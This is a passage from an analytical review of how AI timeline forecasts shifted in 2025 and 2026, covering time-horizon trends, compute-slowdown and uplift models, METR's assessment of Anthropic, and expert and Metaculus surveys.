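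The shape of the horizon trend has an even larger effect. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the model's date for an Automated Coder was 2029. Changing only the trend's shape, to exponential, delayed the date to 2034. With an exponential trend and a shorter doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues changed two of the inputs. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly 1.2 hours, so under the simple rule the old settings imply a wait of 68 months. The lower requirement alone shortens the wait to 59 months, the faster doubling time alone shortens it to 49, and both together shorten it to 43. The modest cut in doubling time matters more than the threefold cut in the requirement because it shortens every doubling.

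### What if computing power grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied what would happen to the horizon trend if companies' computing power grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that better methods come from experiments, which also need chips. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions, that is possible only if the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of horizons.

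As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods. Horizons rose with training computation roughly as the theory requires, though the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call this evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

They then used OpenAI's projections, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. This delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success. Those dates now look much too late, because they rest on the old seven-month doubling time and the best agents already handle tasks of about a week. The delays are still useful for showing that a slowdown matters more for longer horizons, because more of the doublings fall in the slow period.

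Suppose that horizons double every 3.6 months for another year and every seven months after that. A 40-hour horizon then takes 28 months to reach 2,000 hours, eight months longer than if the doubling time had stayed at 3.6 months. It takes 49 months to reach 16,000 hours, which is 18 months longer. The same arithmetic applies if growth slows because companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning.

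The theory leaves out the possibility that researchers' labour, whether human or AI, also limits progress. If labour does limit progress, automated researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, and the delays would be shorter. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't describe a loop in which better AI software speeds up its own improvement.

### A simpler model without time horizons

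In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who led the original time-horizon study, objects that the AI Futures Model depends too heavily on how much easier successive doublings get. His alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use horizons at all. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with β, its two equations are

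growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^p × C^q × S^(−r)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.9 each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents p and q set how much labour and computing power contribute, and r sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises from there.

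Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. He also assumed that going from 50% to 73% would require 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, which is five-fold growth from software multiplied by 2.6-fold growth from chips.

As a rough check with these values, if AI could do 37.5% of the tasks, the middle of his range, reaching 99% at constant growth would take about three years on the most favourable assumption about v and more than eight on the least favourable. The midpoint gives nearly six years, or late 2031. The full model also includes AI speeding up research and slower growth in computing power after 2029, and its median for 99% automation is 2032.

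Kwa chose several assumptions to push the forecast later. In the model, AI never does all of the tasks, and the ones left to people slow down everything else. The model also leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons and any separate effect of superhuman research taste. It still projects that research output will be multiplied by 300 to 3,000 by 2035.

The date depends most on r, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v, how quickly better AI leads to more automation. It falls after 2036 only if both values are pessimistic. It matters little how much of the progress comes from labour rather than computing power, because both are growing fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

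That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses, and he couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model avoids the dispute about the shape of the horizon trend, but it requires estimates of what share of research AI can do and how fast that share is rising. Neither is easy to measure, but studies of real work could measure both directly, whereas no study of today's agents can determine the right horizon for an Automated Coder.

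### Adding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project reached a similar view of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added two other ways of setting the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

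The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

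| Change | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| An Automated Coder means an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

The required uplift is much less uncertain than the required horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than one doubling, whereas Lifland's 2025 range for the required horizon covered nearly 14 doublings. But today's uplift is harder to measure than today's horizon. The low value in the table comes from METR's trial with developers, and METR thought that value was too low. The high value comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

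The growth rate also rests on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later, so the gain above 1 doubled roughly every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the second model was unusually good for its date. The 1.25 was the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 was an average from a later survey, so some of the rise could come from asking different people.

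A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, that a very large uplift doesn't prove AI can work without programmers. If agents make a team 20 times as fast but stop whenever they need a human decision, a company that fired the team would get nothing done. So a forecaster should also look at how often agents finish their work without help.

The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then find the corresponding score. One advantage of using revenue is that customers pay only for what they find useful. But revenue also depends on prices, and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training models.

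All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. I give this agreement little weight, since the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift values.

### Updating on a new measurement

A new time horizon measurement should change a forecast only as far as it helps to tell different growth rates apart. Suppose a forecaster knows that the best horizon a year ago was 8 hours and thinks it equally likely that the doubling time is four months or seven. At the faster rate, today's horizon would be 64 hours, and at the slower rate it would be 26. A new measurement then gives 50 hours, with a 95% interval from 20 to 125.

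The measurement of 50 hours is closer to 64 than to 26, but either growth rate could easily have produced it. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it is about 2.2 times as likely under the faster rate. Even odds therefore become about 2.2 to 1, and the probability of a four-month doubling time rises from 50% to 69%.

The forecaster gets a date by extending both trends to 2,000 hours. The faster trend reaches that point 20 months from now and the slower one in 44. The average wait was 32 months when the two trends were considered equally likely, and it is 27 months with the new probabilities. The table shows how the result depends on the width of the interval.

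| 95% interval around 50 hours | Chance of a four-month doubling time | Average wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 50% | 32 months |
| Factor of 3.5 either way | 61% | 29 months |
| Factor of 2.5 either way | 69% | 27 months |
| Factor of 1.5 either way | 98% | 20 months |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about a factor of 3.5 either way. A single result that uncertain should move the average arrival date by less than three months, even if it looks dramatic on a chart.

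The average of 27 months can also mislead, because in this example the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in either 20 months or 44. It is more useful to know that the chance of getting there within two years has risen from 50% to 69%. A real forecaster would also consider other growth rates and curve shapes, and would allow for errors that affect both the old and new measurements.

The same reasoning works for a whole model. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast became later, because the simulations that fitted both dates had slower growth. This filtering is a sound way to learn from a surprise if one of the simulations is roughly right. But the model had assigned a very low probability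 to a speed-up as large as METR's November estimate, so the surprise may equally mean that the model is wrong.

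## How have forecasts moved after new agent results?

Forecasters mostly pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved back to late 2029, and he now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Large forecasting panels have changed their forecasts much less.

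The table lists the main changes in forecasts by people who follow agent results closely. Each date is a median, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after it. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable, and none of the rows is a forecast of transformative AI.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | 2028 |
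| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | New milestone | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | New milestone | Early 2032 |
| March 2026 | Cotra | Best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
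| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | 2027 |

### Later dates in 2025

Before AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo had already pushed back his median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors. The team kept the original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so the scenario was closer to a fast case than to the team's central forecast.

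Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes he hadn't found yet. That was sensible, given the bug the forecasters later discovered.

In August 2025, after GPT-5's time horizon fell well short of the eight hours that had seemed possible by then, Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The drop from 25% to 15% would follow if the year's results were about half as likely when full automation arrives by 2029 as when it doesn't.

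Greenblatt expected time horizons to double every 170 days, which put 80% success on month-long tasks about four years away. He gave a 25% chance of reaching that level by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. Even then, automating research engineering would probably take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. The 2033 figure barely moved because steady progress in 2025 was also a reason to think progress wouldn't level off soon.

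One reader asked whether Greenblatt's argument put too much weight on one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one. The objection only partly applies, because the argument drew on the whole year. But the 170-day doubling time looks too long in hindsight. Starting from GPT-5, it implies a horizon of 16 to 24 hours by November 2026, depending on which METR suite is used, while press reports describe the latest models finishing tasks of about a working week.

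The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December mainly because it corrected its model, not because of a new agent result. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, and the project attributes much of the change to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Lifland's own median moved by less, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder. Because an Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone, his forecast for the same milestone would have moved by a bit more than two years.

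### The jump in early 2026

In late 2025, when the best measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, someone informally polled METR's staff. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32. These imply a median a little above 20 hours. The old seven-month doubling time would have given about ten hours, so the staff already expected the faster trend to continue. They also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable number.

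On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a similar forecast, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though they were unusually well specified. On 5 March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

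Cotra's January median was too low, but her January range may prove more accurate than her March guess, which may have been an overcorrection. If press reports are right that the best time horizon is now about 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR's new suite includes judgement tasks on which models do worse.

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. They shortened their estimates of the doubling time because METR's revised suite showed faster growth and new models, including Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, a judgement based on his impression of Opus 4.6 rather than on METR's data. They also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

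The forecasters also pointed to revenue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing at an annualised 700% in the first half of the year. At that rate it nearly tripled in six months, well on the way to the fourfold rise Kokotajlo had named as a signpost.

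Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and concluded that progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

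### A quiet summer

In January, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explained why people's forecasts were getting later, just as opinion was starting to shift the other way. He would have been shocked then to see AI research fully automated in 2027. By July he could imagine it, and he found 2028 plausible. He estimated that his forecast had moved about a year earlier overall, mainly because useful agents had arrived early, revenue had grown very rapidly, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research.

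The growth in time horizons didn't change his forecast, since he had expected them to keep doubling every four months. The only evidence for later dates was agents' continued poor performance on messy real-world work.

The AI Futures Project's August update added coding uplift and revenue to its methods. The team described its dates as only slightly earlier, although Kokotajlo's median moved by more than half a year. Lifland and colleagues give these ranges for an Automated Coder:

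| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output because its three methods gave similar dates. Lifland pushed his date back to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

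The team also stated for the first time that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as they technically can, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were vague about this, so small differences between them and the August figures may come from this clarification.

### November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts more than any single time horizon had. Every forecaster in the November update now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

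Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of dating that milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
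| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of it. The only method that gives 2028 uses the staff's own reports, which probably exaggerate how much AI helps.

The AI Futures Model did badly at predicting METR's finding. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large. The team tried different parameter values and changes to the model's structure to find the cause, but it calls this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Its top candidate is coding by AI that is close to an Automated Coder.

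Two of the team's other results suggest that AI's research judgement may be better than the model assumed, or that the same gain in ability may now speed up research more. In the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The team also infers that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have added more to uplift than earlier points did. Better judgement or a larger speed-up would undo part of December's correction, when the forecasters lowered their expectations of how much AI would help before full automation.

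Halstead had already noted in August that the forecasting model didn't use research taste as an indicator of timelines, although Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in preliminary tests on research tasks with checkable answers. Some of the forecasting model's inputs also hadn't changed since December.

The surprise should reduce confidence in the model as well as bring its dates forward. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and gave a speed-up this large a 30% chance if the model was badly wrong. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise the chance that the model is badly wrong from 10% to about 45%. If it is badly wrong, the simulations that survive the filtering would be a poor guide to what comes next.

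Part of the move must come from better measurement, not faster progress. In August the team judged that uplift, the speed-up due to AI, was further behind AI 2027 than the other measures it graded. In November it calculated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift can't have improved that much in three months, so the August estimate was probably too low, the November one is too high, or both.

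Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, citing METR's assessment and AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Davidson updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

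Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wrote in March that transformative AI arriving within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. In a later interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

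Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of these people were making updates they should have made months earlier. This is partly right. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment. But an outside check on a company's claims about itself is new evidence even when it confirms them. Mowshowitz also thinks some people have now updated too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

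### Forecasters who moved less

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. The main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is weak evidence about what happens afterward. People who expect a long wait after that point often argue that a superhuman AI researcher would still need data from other fields to match the experts in them. METR's assessment doesn't address that argument, so someone who found it convincing in October has no reason to drop it now. This is a good reason to move the forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher by more than the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

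Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in late November, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both thought the difference between their probabilities was small compared with their agreement that society needs a plan for either case.

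The largest gap is between these individuals and the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, said 2047. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so their unconditional median is later, around 2057.

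The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too low. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by about 2030, but at METR's latest doubling time that was only five months away. This doesn't make the 2050 forecast wrong, because a panellist may doubt that performance on software tasks predicts much about every other occupation. But it does suggest that the experts weren't following the software trend closely.

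The panel came to expect somewhat more impact from AI. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025 and November 2030 in mid-2026, when half the probability fell between March 2028 and October 2036. The median moved seven months later, but the passage of time alone would have moved it further. The 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, and removing the probability it placed on dates before mid-2026 would have pushed its median to roughly 2033. Forecasters must have found other reasons to bring the date forward by two or three years.

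Metaculus forecasts also suggest that AGI may not amount to transformative AI. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, well short of the 20 to 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, though only 35 people had answered. Both the panel's forecasts and these Metaculus figures predate METR's assessment by months.

### Did forecasters update too slowly?

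Forecasters whose probabilities are sound can't predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they expect to say 40% next month, they should say 40% now. A long run of moves in one direction is therefore a warning sign. Kokotajlo's dates moved later twice and then earlier three times, which is too short a run to be a warning sign. If each move is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

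Short-term forecasts are a better test because we can check them. METR's staff, Cotra and the expert panel all expected time horizons to grow more slowly in 2026 than METR seems to have found, even though METR's staff and Cotra knew the data as well as anyone. But these forecasts cover the same measure in the same year, so their errors amount to one surprise, which a single burst of progress could have caused.

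Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is useful evidence against dismissing the companies' forecasts as hype, but after 18 months of fast progress, whoever was most optimistic at the start will look more accurate. People who doubted the fastest scenarios would have looked better in the same comparison in August 2025.

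The forecasters also rely heavily on one another. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast coding uplift is growing partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, and his estimate of today's uplift draws on a private figure from Greenblatt. The November update uses a simple model of Davidson's, and METR's assessment also changed Davidson's views. If ten people each judge that METR's assessment would be three times as likely if AI research were about to be automated than if it weren't, the odds of automation should triple only once, because they are all responding to the same evidence. Treating their ten updates as independent would multiply the odds by almost 60,000. Because they all rely on METR, they could also all be wrong for the same reason. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, most of November's updates were too large.
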